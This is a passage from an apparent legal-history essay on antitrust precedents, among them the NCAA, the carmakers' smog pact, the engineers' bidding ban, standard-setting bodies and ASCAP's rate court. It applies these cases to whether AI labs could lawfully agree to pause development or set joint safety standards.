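The NCAA began limiting televised football in 1951 because it feared that people would stay at home instead of buying tickets. When the University of Pennsylvania announced that year that it would televise all its home games, the NCAA declared it a member in bad standing, its four visiting opponents refused to play, and the university gave in. Under the plan for 1982–1985, two networks could each show 14 broadcasts a season, and no team could appear more than six times in two years. Prices hardly varied with audience size. In 1981 a group of colleges with big football programmes signed a better contract with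 NBC. The NCAA threatened to punish any college that took part, in other sports as well as football. The universities of Oklahoma and Georgia, which belonged to the group, sued.

The Court would normally have condemned such limits on price and output per se, but it agreed to hear the NCAA's reasons because football requires some cooperation. It demanded those reasons without first requiring a detailed study of the market, an approach that later courts developed into the "quick look".

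The Supreme Court rejected the NCAA's argument that it was selling football jointly, as ASCAP sold music. The Court found that colleges still sold their games individually, at prices they could not freely negotiate, and that no college could televise its games outside the NCAA's television plan. ASCAP, by contrast, had never limited how much music anyone could sell or play.

The NCAA's other two defences also failed. The trial court had found no evidence that television still reduced ticket sales. Even if it did, the NCAA was asking for protection because live games could not compete with televised ones, and the Court had rejected the argument that competition itself was unreasonable in an earlier case about engineers. Keeping the teams evenly matched was a legitimate aim, since close games attract more viewers. But the plan did not limit what a college could spend on football, and college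 basketball had stayed competitive without any such plan. If the limits had made football more attractive, people would have watched more of it, but the trial court found that they would watch more without the limits.

That finding held up. The National Football Foundation's *Far Reaching Impact of 1984 Supreme Court Case on College Football* (2017) reports that 89 games were televised the year before the decision and nearly 200 the year after.

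Judge Ralph Winter compared the two arrangements a few months later, in a separate opinion in the Second Circuit's local-television case. If the NCAA had merely offered networks a package of games and left each college free to sell its own, he wrote, a court would have dismissed the suit at the outset. In his view, a non-exclusive licence cannot harm competition as long as the sellers have not agreed among themselves to avoid individual deals and nothing else artificially prevents such deals. His colleagues decided only that the stations had failed to prove their case.

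### Questions for any joint arrangement

No court has adopted the following list as a test, but between them the decisions of 1979–1984 turned largely on these questions:

1. What can the parties offer together that none of them could offer alone?
2. Does that product depend on the restriction in dispute, or could they offer it without the restriction?
3. Can each party still act independently, in practice as well as on paper?
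4. Do customers get more of what they want, or less?
5. Can anyone outside the group correct it if it abuses its position?

Suppose twelve museums in one city each charge $15 for a ticket, and together they sell a $60 pass that admits a visitor to all of them for a week. A court would very likely allow the pass. The museums have agreed on its price, but none of them could sell it alone, and they cannot sell it together without setting a price. Each museum still sets the price of its own tickets, so a tourist who wants to see only two can pay $30 instead. A pass holder pays nothing extra to visit a fifth museum, so the pass probably increases visits overall. No court supervises the price of the pass, but that matters less while the museums compete on single tickets.

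Now suppose the museums also agree that none of them will charge less than $15 at the door or open free on Sundays, because cheap entry would hurt sales of the pass. The pass can exist without this agreement. Some tourists would then stop buying it, but only because they had found a better deal. The agreement sets a minimum price, so each museum loses the freedom to charge less, and visitors who would have come on a free Sunday may not come at all. The museums could not defend it by citing the benefits of the pass, just as the NCAA could not defend its television limits by arguing that football needs rules.

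## 1953–1990: safety and public benefit as a defence

Labs that agreed to slow down would say that the agreement kept people safe, since they could hardly claim, as ASCAP did, that they were giving customers more. Engineers, dentists and lawyers have all taken defences of this kind to the Supreme Court and lost. But in the first big case about safety and cooperation, the Justice Department accused carmakers of using joint research on pollution controls to hold those controls back.

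### The carmakers' joint programme

In the early 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit, a biochemist at the California Institute of Technology, worked out that Los Angeles smog formed when sunlight acted on unburned fuel and nitrogen oxides, much of which came from cars. According to the Pop History Dig, a popular history website, a county official wrote to Henry Ford II in February 1953 to ask what his company was doing about exhaust. Ford's staff replied that the company had done no research on eliminating the fumes because they dispersed quickly. That year the carmakers agreed to study the problem together through their trade group, the Automobile Manufacturers Association.

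On 1 July 1955 the carmakers signed a cross-licence that let each company use the others' pollution-control patents without paying royalties. They also promised to exchange technical data through one of their association's committees. *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (Real, 1973) adds that no company could publish its development data, or offer a finished device to the public, unless all the others agreed. The federal government had encouraged the carmakers to cooperate, as TIME magazine reported when the case began.

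The programme produced engineering work. A list of its reports includes 80 papers that one panel received between October 1967 and June 1969, among them Ford's on ceramic exhaust reactors and Toyota's on catalytic converters. But few new controls had reached the cars. In a speech in June 1964, S. Smith Griswold, who ran Los Angeles County's air pollution agency, said the pact had mainly guaranteed that no manufacturer would "break ranks" and compete. Ralph Nader, then starting out as a consumer advocate, urged the Justice Department to treat this as an antitrust violation.

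A grand jury investigated for eighteen months, and the government then dismissed it without an indictment. Justice Department policy was generally not to bring criminal charges in a new kind of case, so on 10 January 1969 the department filed a civil suit against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and the association.

The Justice Department's suit alleged that the companies had agreed not to compete in researching, making or installing pollution controls. Fifteen states made much the same allegations, with dates, in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). One device, positive crankcase ventilation, fed unburned gases back into the engine. According to the states, the companies could have fitted it nationwide on 1962 models, and some were willing to, but in 1961 they agreed to wait until the 1963 models everywhere outside California.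 In late 1962 they allegedly agreed to delay an improved version that California's regulator had said it would make compulsory. The Justice Department also alleged that the companies had falsely claimed that fitting exhaust controls to all 1966 models was technologically impossible, and that they fitted the controls only because outside firms had developed similar devices.

### How joint research could slow research down

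The plaintiffs in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution MDL No. 31* alleged that the carmakers' sharing of inventions slowed research, although sharing should speed it up by sparing companies from solving the same problem twice. The appeals court took their allegations as true for the purposes of the appeal (Ely, 1973). The plaintiffs said the carmakers had three motives for delay. Pollution controls made cars more expensive without making them more attractive, because a driver who paid for cleaner exhaust breathed the same air as everybody else. The first company to perfect a device might win exclusive contracts with government buyers. And once a working device existed, legislators might require it on every car.

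Few buyers had asked for the crankcase device, which cost them $5 to $10 per car. American factories built about 8.6 million passenger cars in 1966. At that rate, fitting the device to every new car would have cost buyers $43–86 million a year.

Without the pact, a company that invented a good device could have sold it to its rivals, and a company that fell behind risked having to buy one. The cross-licence removed both incentives. An inventor had to share its device with its rivals for free and needed their consent to announce it, while a company that did no research got everyone else's results free. A company could therefore sincerely support the joint programme and still have little reason to hurry.

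The carmakers denied the allegations and argued that they would have achieved less separately. Chrysler warned that the suit would discourage the joint work the government wanted. Judge Manuel Real, who later handled the private suits, called the results of the cooperation "less than spectacular". He noted, however, that Chrysler had insisted on its own approach, modifying engines instead of adding devices. No court ever decided whether the pact had delayed anything. The incentive argument is convincing, but the history doesn't prove it, because nobody can observe what four competing research programmes would have produced.

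AI labs could create the same problem if they shared their safety research and also gave each other a veto over using or publishing it. The pausing scheme that Felstead analyses would stop labs from publishing research related to a model that had failed a safety test. The labs would have a better reason for this than the carmakers had for their pact, since a paper about a dangerous capability may help someone reproduce it. But a rule that also covered research on safeguards would be hard to distinguish from the carmakers' pact.

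### The decree and the failed private suits

After eight months of negotiation the parties settled, and Judge Jesse Curtis entered a consent decree on 29 October 1969. It barred the companies from conspiring to hold back pollution controls. It also barred them from agreeing with each other to:

- delay installing a device, or limit each company's freedom to choose its own date;
- exchange confidential research on pollution controls;
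- license each other's future patents in this field;
- restrict publicity about research;
- value outside inventors' patents jointly, or insist that an inventor who sold to one of them offer the others equally good terms;
- file certain joint statements with the agencies that set emission and safety standards, or refrain from filing individual ones.

The last of these terms dealt with a less obvious danger, that companies could keep information from a regulator by answering its questions jointly. A regulator often has to ask the industry what is technically possible. One of four companies answering separately may admit that it can meet a stricter standard, but a joint answer contains only what all four are willing to say.

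States and cities objected to the settlement because the carmakers admitted nothing, and an admission would have helped the states and cities claim treble damages. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California explained in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969) that the companies would not have settled if they had to make an admission. But the court ordered the Justice Department to keep the grand jury's evidence so that claimants could request it if they showed good cause.

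The claimants then filed their own suits. In the law review note *Sherman Act*, Fowler (1971) thought they had a strong case. He argued that if it is illegal per se to sell a product at a fixed price, it must be at least as bad to keep the product off the market altogether. The courts never reached that question. In 1973 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the claims for damages because the states and cities had not suffered the injury to a commercial business that it thought the statute required.

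That left their request for an injunction requiring the carmakers to fit pollution controls, free or at a reduced price, to all the cars they had sold without them, and to repay owners who had already bought the equipment. Real assumed for the sake of argument that the carmakers had agreed to delay, but he dismissed the cases because he thought the plaintiffs were trying to "squeeze a nuisance body into an antitrust form". Duniway (1976), in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, upheld the dismissal for the Ninth Circuit. An injunction in an antitrust case could end a violation, take away its benefits or restore competition. The plaintiffs had conceded that the carmakers were now "competing like crazy" and that the remaining harm was environmental.

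So the carmakers paid no damages for an agreement that had allegedly made the air worse for millions of people. AI subscribers suing over a pause would be in a better position than the smog plaintiffs, because they paid the defendants for a product and could claim the agreement made it worse. People harmed by an unsafe model they had never bought would have much more trouble.

In August 1981 the Justice Department agreed with the carmakers not to renew some of the decree's restrictions. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected. Curtis (1981), in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc*, cancelled the deal because the department had skipped the public procedure that the law required.

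The parties tried again, and the court entered its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) that November. The companies could now do joint research and file joint statements with regulators. They could also make agreements about publicity, future patents and outsiders' inventions if they sent copies to the department. They still could not agree to delay a device, limit each other's choice of when to install one, or hold back individual statements to regulators. All the restrictions ended after five years.

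The 1982 version is probably the better guide for AI labs. By then the government was willing to let rivals research safety together, but not to let them agree on when to use what they found. (The European Commission drew a similar line in 2021, when it penalised German carmakers for agreeing to limit how well they cleaned diesel exhaust.)

### The engineers' ban on bidding

Unlike the carmakers, the National Society of Professional Engineers had to defend its rule at trial. Its reasons were close to those that AI labs give for slowing down.

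The society's code of ethics prohibited competitive bidding. A client had to choose an engineer on reputation before discussing the fee. If they couldn't agree, the client could drop that engineer and approach another, but could not compare prices before choosing. If a town asked three firms what they would charge to design a bridge, all three had to refuse to say, and to withdraw if the town insisted on a price.

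The government sued in 1972. The society replied that bidding would endanger the public by making buildings and bridges less safe. It argued that an engineer who won a job with a low price would have to save money somewhere, perhaps by spending less time on the design or checking it less carefully, and that careful engineers would lose work to careless ones. AI labs describe the same "race to the bottom", except that they compete on release dates instead of design fees.

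In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the prediction was true. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, called the defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The trial court had made no finding on the prediction, and Stevens said none was needed, because even under the rule of reason a defendant may not argue that competition is bad in its industry.

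He reasoned that Congress had chosen competition as the general rule for the American economy when it passed the Sherman Act. Congress may have been wrong about some industries, but correcting the mistake was its job. If judges could make exceptions, every cartel trial would become an argument about whether the industry is better off with a cartel.

Stevens also thought the society had too narrow an idea of competition. Buyers care about quality and safety as well as price. A town that receives three bids can still pay more for an engineer with a better record. The ban stopped all clients from comparing engineers on both price and quality, even experienced clients with simple projects.

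He then considered whether public safety should make a difference, and decided it should not. Cars, medicines, food and aircraft parts can all kill people if badly made. If danger were enough to justify an agreement not to compete, the exception would cover a large part of the economy.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) treats this decision as a serious obstacle even if a pause escapes the per se rule. A court following Stevens would have no reason to consider a lab's evidence that racing makes accidents more likely, however strong that evidence was.

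The engineers' case suggests two qualifications. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed that the ban was illegal but did not want to outlaw every professional rule that reduced competition overall. Stevens left the society free to propose a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. Such bids mislead clients about what their money will buy, so a rule against them would help clients choose.

### Dentists and defence lawyers

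In the 1970s dental insurers began asking for patients' X-rays to check whether a treatment was necessary before paying for it. Many dentists disliked this, and some in Indiana formed a federation whose members promised not to send any. The federation had fewer than 100 members, but they included about two-thirds of the dentists around Lafayette. The FTC ruled that the promise was illegal.

The dentists said they were protecting patients. A dentist cannot make a diagnosis from an X-ray alone, so an insurer that relied on one might refuse to pay for treatment that a patient needed. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), a unanimous Supreme Court found this defence no better than the engineers'. The dentists were arguing that customers would make dangerous choices if they got the information they wanted. Justice White added that the evidence did not support the dentists. The insurers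 employed dentists to review difficult cases, and nobody had shown that a patient had received worse care because an insurer had seen an X-ray.

The federation also argued that the insurers were breaking Indiana law by letting unqualified staff evaluate X-rays. White replied that even if they were, competitors may not conspire to stop it. Courts might give labs the same answer if they agreed among themselves to enforce a safety law they thought a rival was violating.

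The lawyers in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) had a more sympathetic cause. About 100 private lawyers in Washington, DC, regularly defended people who could not afford a lawyer. The city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour outside it, rates that dated from 1970. Officials agreed that the rates were too low but did not raise them. In September 1983 most of the lawyers stopped taking new cases, and within about two weeks the city offered $35 an hour for all work. This would raise the fee for a case with ten hours in court and twenty hours of preparation from $700 to $1,050.

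The lawyers argued that higher pay would improve the legal defence that the Constitution guarantees to the poor. Stevens, again writing for the majority, was willing to assume that they were right, and even that the city would not have raised the fees without the boycott. He still held that the boycott was illegal per se, whatever its purpose, because the lawyers were competitors who had agreed to withhold their services until they got a higher price.

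The lawyers had also argued that such a small group could do little damage to competition. Three justices thought the FTC should have had to prove that the lawyers had market power. Stevens compared the per se rule to a speed limit. Many people speed without hurting anyone, but the police do not have to prove that a particular driver was dangerous.

The boycott was also a political protest, and the lawyers claimed First Amendment protection. Stevens distinguished it from a famous civil rights boycott because the lawyers stood to gain financially. Labs would have some trouble on this point too, because a pause would save them a great deal of money on training, even though they might lose customers.

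The Court has not abandoned these decisions. When it refused in *Alston* to give college sport special treatment for its social value, Justice Neil Gorsuch cited the engineers' and trial lawyers' cases as examples.

### How much room is left for safety

The labs' best reply would be to accept all of this and argue that their rule improves the product or corrects a market failure that prevents competition from working properly. They would not claim that competition is harmful.

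*California Dental* offers some support for this. In that case, a dental association limited advertising about discounts and the quality of care. Patients can't easily check such claims, and if they can't tell good dentists from bad ones, the market may not reward the good ones. The Supreme Court therefore thought the restrictions might help competition, and the association won when the case went back to the appeals court.

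In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), a federal appeals court went further. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the eight Ivy League universities had agreed to give financial aid only to students who needed it, and to compare their offers so that a student admitted to several of them would pay about the same at each. The trial judge condemned the agreement after a quick look. The appeals court told him to consider whether it let poorer students attend universities they could not otherwise afford, and whether a more varied student body improved every student's education. The case settled before he did.

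An agreement to publish safety test results in a common format would fit this reasoning well. Businesses buying an AI model can't easily tell how it was tested, and comparable results would help them choose. A promise to run certain tests before release could fit too, as long as each lab decided for itself how to respond to the results. Courts have accepted many safety standards that competitors wrote together.

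The safety argument gets weaker as the agreement moves from informing customers to limiting what they can buy. The engineers could have published guidance on spotting suspiciously low bids, but they chose to prevent clients from seeing bids at all. Similarly, a lab that thinks a rival's model is unsafe can say so and publish its evidence, and a judge would ask why publishing the evidence was not enough.

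The labs can reasonably answer that information protects only the person who uses it. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will not be customers, and a customer who knows about the danger may buy the model anyway because it is useful. Economists call this an externality, which is a market failure. But this answer raises the earlier difficulty again, because the benefit goes largely to people who are not customers. In *California Dental* and *Brown*, the people who were supposed to benefit were the customers, who were patients and students.

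Smog was also an externality, and the Ninth Circuit held that antitrust law gave it no power to order a remedy for dirty air. That ruling concerned remedies, so it does not strictly prevent a court from treating public safety as a defence. Still, it would be strange for courts applying the same law to consider public health when defendants raise it but not when victims do.

Labs could argue that a joint precaution against a public risk would also increase their sales in the long run, because one serious accident might frighten people away from every company's models. In an invented example, the labs have 100 million subscribers between them, an accident would drive away half of them for a year, and a pause would cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 4%. The pause would then save an expected 6% of 50 million, or 3 million, subscriptions for a year. The labs would need evidence for each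 of those figures, and a court would compare the result with what all 100 million subscribers lost while they waited for better models. The NCAA similarly claimed that limiting televised football would make the sport more attractive, and it lost on the facts.

Stevens rejected the engineers' defence because he thought Congress, not the engineers, should decide when an industry is too dangerous for competition. Felstead thinks a court might still be more generous to a monitored pause that only a failed safety test could trigger, because the possible harm is much greater than anything the engineers were worried about. That is possible, but Stevens's reason did not depend on the size of the danger.

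## 1961–2008: when competitors set safety standards together

The engineers who banned competitive bidding lost in the Supreme Court, but engineers had also been writing safety codes together for decades, and courts regard that as a legitimate activity for a trade association. Writing a code still lets competitors decide together whose products are good enough, and the lawsuits began when some of them used that power against a rival.

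### How a voluntary standard gains force

Ignoring a private standard can ruin a manufacturer, even though the standard is in principle only advice. When a committee publishes requirements for a boiler or an electrical cable, testing laboratories may refuse to put their label on products that don't meet them, and insurers and large customers may refuse to accept products without the label. Legislators, who rarely have the staff to write technical rules, often copy the standard into law.

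The National Electrical Code gained force in all of these ways. Its publisher, the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), is a private organisation, but laboratories certify products against the code and many states and cities have adopted it. The 1986 *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae* counted 32,000 standards from more than 420 private organisations.

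Federal regulators also borrow private standards. In 1971 they adopted a private standard from 1969 that limited workplace exposure to benzene, a toxic solvent, to 10 parts per million. *Private Standards and the Benzene Case* (The Regulatory Review, 2022) criticizes the courts that later reviewed benzene regulation for not explaining where such standards come from. In 1995 Congress told federal agencies to use private consensus standards whenever feasible, according to *Managing Best Practices*, an article in the workplace-safety magazine ISHN.

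Buyers benefit from safety standards, since few of them can test a boiler's safety devices themselves. A good standard also helps an unknown manufacturer show that its product is safe. But the people who know enough to write one often work for companies that already sell the product. Those companies can avoid competing with a new design on quality or price if they persuade a committee to reject it.

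### A burner without gas

Radiant Burners, an Illinois company, made a ceramic gas burner for heating buildings. The American Gas Association tested burners and gave its seal of approval to those that passed, but it refused to approve this one. The company sued the association and ten of its members, including gas suppliers and rival manufacturers. It alleged that the tests were not objective because competitors influenced them, and that two gas distributors would not supply gas for its burners. The association's members included practically all the gas utilities, according to the complaint in Radiant Burners (1958).

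The trial court dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court reinstated it in *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co* (1961), as the federal government had urged. The Court compared the allegations to a group boycott, in which companies jointly refuse to deal with a competitor. The justices had to assume that the allegations were true, so they did not decide whether the tests were rigged, and awarded no damages.

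The refusal to supply gas made this case easier than most, because even a customer who trusted the burner without the seal could not have used it.

### The boiler code

If the water in a heating boiler gets too low, the boiler can overheat or explode. The boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) therefore required an automatic device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of the gauge. The code was formally only advice, but 46 states had adopted it.

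McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these cutoffs for decades. In early 1971 a newer company, Hydrolevel, won over Brooklyn Union Gas, an important McDonnell & Miller customer. Hydrolevel's device used a fixed probe with a short time delay, so that it would not shut off the boiler every time the water bubbled.

John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. The letter went out under another executive's name. ASME's staff passed it to Hardin, who could answer without consulting his subcommittee as long as he called the answer "unofficial". Hardin replied that with a delay there was "no positive assurance" that the water would stay at a safe level, and an ASME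 employee signed the reply without checking it.

The reply was misleading, because a delay is safe if the probe is high enough. Suppose the water falls an inch a minute and the delay lasts 15 seconds. The water then drops a quarter of an inch before the fuel stops, so a probe half an inch above the critical level leaves a quarter-inch margin. But McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's device violated the code.

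After Hydrolevel complained, ASME issued a correction in June 1972, conceding that the code did not prohibit time delays. James, by then chairman of the subcommittee, suggested the warning paragraph at the end. Customers remained wary of Hydrolevel's product. After a newspaper reported the affair in 1974, ASME investigated and found that its officials had acted properly. James's part in the original letter came out only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel then sued, but before the trial it sold its assets, apart from the lawsuit, for salvage.

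McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer, an insurance company, for $75,000. ASME continued to fight the case, arguing that it should not have to pay for volunteers who had deceived it. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), the Supreme Court held it liable by six votes to three. Justice Blackmun applied the rule of "apparent authority", under which an organisation is liable for people who appear to outsiders to speak for it, even if they are acting in their own interest. He reasoned that if ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have an incentive to know as little as possible about what its committees were doing.

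Hoke (2011), in *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior*, puts the judgment against ASME at $4.5 million, more than five times what the two companies paid together, although ASME had gained nothing from the scheme. Justice Powell, dissenting, thought this unfair and doubted that ASME could prevent another such fraud. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and it might stop answering them.

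Powell was probably too pessimistic. ASME had already begun to publish its written interpretations, and reviewing them for publication had exposed some errors. At the NFPA, the whole responsible panel now votes on each formal interpretation, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor. An AI industry body would need similar checks if its staff or volunteers answered questions about whether a model met its standard, because the body could be liable for a dishonest answer.

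Blackmun left open the question of a "good-faith interpretation" with reasonable support in health or safety, noting that nobody was challenging one. A committee that honestly considers a product dangerous is therefore in a much better position than Hardin was, even if it is wrong.

### The packed meeting

Electricians run wires through protective tubes called conduit, which were usually made of steel for many years. In 1978 the manufacturer Indian Head, which traded as Carlon, asked the NFPA to change the National Electrical Code to allow its flexible plastic conduit. The responsible panel agreed in December 1979. The proposal then needed only a simple majority of the members who attended the NFPA's 1980 annual meeting.

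Allied Tube & Conduit, the largest American producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to fill that meeting with new members. Allied alone paid the membership fees and expenses of 155 people, including its own employees and sales agents, so that they could vote against plastic conduit. The proposal lost by four votes, so it would have passed if five of those 155 had stayed at home.

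Carlon appealed to the NFPA's board, which turned it down, and then sued. A jury found that packing the meeting had "subverted" the NFPA's consensus process and unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded Carlon $3.8 million, which would become $11.4 million after trebling.

The trial judge nevertheless threw out the verdict. He thought the steel companies had in effect been lobbying the government, which the antitrust laws allow.

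### The right to lobby, and why Allied Tube could not use it

This protection is called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court decisions of the 1960s. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt competing trucking companies. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not prohibit companies from jointly asking the government to restrict competition. It reasoned that representative government depends on people being able to tell officials what they want, and that the First Amendment protects the right to petition. Competitors may ask for a law even if their motive is to damage a rival.

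Allied had two arguments for the same protection. Since so many states and cities adopted the electrical code almost automatically, the NFPA was practically a legislature. And even if it wasn't, influencing the code was the most effective way to influence the law. (In a separate case in Illinois, as the government's lawyers pointed out, Allied had argued that the doctrine did *not* cover the NFPA.)

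The Supreme Court rejected both arguments, seven votes to two, in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). Justice William Brennan wrote that the NFPA had no official authority, that many of its members had a financial reason to restrict competition, and that they did not become legislators when a legislature copied their code. He accepted that companies are sometimes immune from antitrust liability when they influence the government indirectly, as the railroads did by appealing to the public. But the railroads had campaigned in open politics, where people expect partisanship, while the steel companies had used their votes inside a private body that people trusted to decide on technical merit.

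Allied had followed the NFPA's rules to the letter, but Brennan did not think that was enough. An association's rules cannot make its members' conduct lawful if those rules let biased members control the result.

The ruling denied protection only to companies that had a financial interest and helped set the standard, and only for the harm that the standard did "of its own force in the marketplace", through people such as insurers and inspectors who relied on it. It did not make them liable for asking a city council to ban plastic conduit. Allied could also have given the NFPA accurate information about the dangers of plastic, which the Justice Department and the FTC said would generally be lawful.

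AI labs can therefore jointly ask Congress for a law that requires safety tests or even imposes a pause. They would lose this protection if they agreed to impose the same rule on themselves, and saying they hoped Congress would copy it later would not help them much. The carmakers gave up part of this freedom in 1969, when they accepted a decree that barred certain joint statements to regulators.

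### A two-year wait for approval

One week before *Allied Tube*, Consolidated Metal Products lost a similar-looking case. The company made sucker rods, the long steel rods that connect the pump at the bottom of an oil well to the machinery above it. Other manufacturers forged each rod from one piece of steel. Consolidated screwed separate ends onto a shaft, which was cheaper, and sold nearly 12 million feet of its rods in 1981.

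In June 1981, Consolidated applied to use the monogram of the American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association. Buyers use the monogram to identify equipment that meets API's specifications. (API still licenses it, and requires users to have a working quality management system (API 2026).) API's staff doubted that the specification covered Consolidated's new rod, and a committee questioned the rod's strength. API wrote a specification for such rods in January 1983 and licensed Consolidated's in April, 22 months after the application. Consolidated sued a week later.

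In *Consolidated Metal Products, Inc. v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for API without a trial. Judge John Minor Wisdom was willing to assume that the delay had been unjustified. But oil companies could buy rods without the monogram, and had bought many. Nobody forced them to follow API's advice, whereas Radiant Burners' customers could not get gas for their burners. Wisdom held that an association that evaluates products but does not constrain anyone to follow its opinion does not commit a per se violation by failing to approve a product.

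Consolidated's claim also failed under the rule of reason. The company showed that it had lost sales but had little evidence about the wider market, and it no longer claimed that its competitors had conspired with API. The specification set measurable requirements for strength and dimensions. The manufacturers' subcommittee had left the decision to the users' subcommittee, whose members had no obvious reason to keep a cheaper rod off the market. At the same meeting, the users accepted that another unconventional rod, with welded ends, could meet the specification. Judge Wisdom concluded that standards bodies sometimes make mistakes and that one mistake does not prove a conspiracy.

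He had a good argument, but it depends on buyers being able to judge products for themselves. An oil company can test a rod in a well, while a family buying a boiler will usually rely on the label. Losing the label could therefore hurt a boiler manufacturer almost as much as a ban.

### What makes a standard defensible

Wisdom also said that missing procedural safeguards cannot decide an antitrust case, while Brennan made safeguards central to *Allied Tube*. The two views are compatible because bad procedure, though not itself an offence, makes it much easier for rivals to rig the result and for a plaintiff to prove that they did. Standards bodies therefore have good reason to adopt safeguards, and a 2004 statute gives those that do some protection from damages.

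Open membership lets a newcomer propose a change and argue for it, as Carlon did. It also let the steel companies buy their majority, so it has to be combined with balanced voting. The NFPA's panels included electricians, builders, hospitals and testing laboratories as well as manufacturers, and the relevant panel had approved plastic conduit before the annual meeting overruled it. If the NFPA had capped each interest group at a third of the final vote, the steel industry would have needed support from other groups even if Allied had recruited 1,500 people instead of 155. AI labs could not achieve this balance in a body where only labs vote.

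Decisions should rest on technical grounds that are specific enough for an outsider to check. API could point to written requirements for steel and threads, whereas Radiant Burners alleged that its competitors could influence the tests it faced. A rule that AI models must be "responsibly developed" would let a committee fail any model its members disliked. A published test with a fixed pass mark would make that harder.

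Members should also disclose their interests. In the 1990s Rambus, which designs computer memory technology, belonged to a committee that set standards for memory chips. It did not reveal that it was seeking patents on technology the committee was considering, and it later demanded royalties from manufacturers that followed the standards. The FTC found that Rambus had deceived the committee and illegally gained a monopoly. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, reversed that decision in *Rambus Inc. v. FTC* (2008) because the FTC had not shown that the committee would have chosen different technology if it had known about Rambus's patent plans. The committee might only have insisted on reasonable royalties, and the court did not think that using deception to charge more was enough to prove harm to competition. The judges also found the committee's disclosure rules vague. An AI standards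 body would be wise to write clear disclosure rules that cover patents and any financial stake in a test, since antitrust law may not help if a member conceals them.

A rejected company needs a quick appeal to people who did not make the original decision. Hydrolevel's complaint went back to a subcommittee that James chaired, and the correction came about fourteen months after the original letter. An AI model could become obsolete in that time.

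Freedom to sell products that do not conform is probably the most important condition, because it limits the damage when the other conditions fail. If a committee wrongly rejects a product, some customers can still buy it and discover the mistake. Labs would give up this freedom if they all promised not to release a model that failed a test. Even if the promise excluded no outsiders, it would still be an agreement between competitors to withhold their own products, and none of the companies in these four cases had to defend such an agreement.

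## 1971–2026: how collecting societies fared under continuing supervision

American courts upheld ASCAP's blanket licence in the 1980s partly because a customer who disliked the fee could ask the rate court for a lower one. The local television stations that lost their antitrust case in 1984 asked the rate court to lower theirs. It did not rule until 1993, but the terms it set made the per-program licence practical for many stations that had never found it worth buying. BMI had no rate court until 1994.

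### Why music publishers wanted to leave for streaming only

Internet radio put more strain on the system than television had. Pandora, launched in 2005, uses software to choose songs for each listener. It paid about 60% of its revenue to record companies for the recordings it played, and about 4% to all the collecting societies combined for the songs. Publishers blamed this gap on the decrees, which oblige ASCAP and BMI to license anyone who applies.

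A publisher could leave a society altogether, but it would then have to license every bar and radio station itself. The big publishers wanted to withdraw only their streaming rights, which became known as partial withdrawal. ASCAP changed its rules in 2011 to let them, and BMI later agreed too.

Pandora now had to bargain with each publisher. EMI settled for 1.85%, ASCAP's standard rate for internet music services. Sony then got 5% and Universal 7.5%, but these were "industry-wide" rates, meaning what Pandora would have paid if one publisher had owned every song. BMI's share of the music was about 45%, so the two deals were equivalent to BMI charging 2.25% and 3.38%, compared with the 1.75% it was actually charging.

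In September 2013 Judge Denise Cote, who ran ASCAP's rate court, ruled that the decree did not allow partial withdrawal. If ASCAP could license a song to radio stations, it had to license it to Pandora. Three months later Judge Louis Stanton, her counterpart for BMI, ruled that if a publisher withdrew a song from Pandora, BMI could not license it to anyone. Under either ruling, publishers could not use a society to license small customers while bargaining alone with large ones. The Second Circuit upheld Cote's ruling in *Pandora Media v. American Society of Composers, Authors & Publishers* (2015).

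### Two judges set a price for Pandora

A rate court tries to find the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on, usually by looking at similar deals, called benchmarks. This is somewhat circular in music, because most buyers and sellers bargain with the rate court in mind. The publishers' direct deals with Pandora seemed to avoid this problem, and both societies relied on them.

The two cases came before the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, in *In re Petition of Pandora Media, Inc* (2014), and *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. Pandora Media, Inc* (2015). The rates are percentages of Pandora's revenue:

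| Licence | Society sought | Pandora sought | Court set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCAP, 2011–2015 | 1.85% for 2011–2012, 2.50% for 2013, 3.00% for 2014–2015 | 1.70% | 1.85% |
| BMI, 2013–2016 | 2.5% | 1.7–1.85% | 2.5% |

ASCAP was slightly larger than BMI but got the lower rate. On revenue of $600 million, about what Pandora earned in its 2014 financial year, ASCAP would receive $11.1 million and BMI $15 million.

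The judges disagreed about the direct deals. Before signing with Sony in 2012, Pandora asked for a list of Sony's songs so that it could remove them if the talks failed, but never received one. A Sony executive testified that Pandora's lawyer had told him the list was unnecessary. Cote did not believe the executive, and she found that ASCAP had not shown that the publishers' deals came from a competitive market. Stanton heard the same executive testify, believed him and used the deals as his main benchmarks. Cote also found that Pandora was a form of radio, but Stanton wrote that "Pandora is not radio", as quoted by Complete Music Update.

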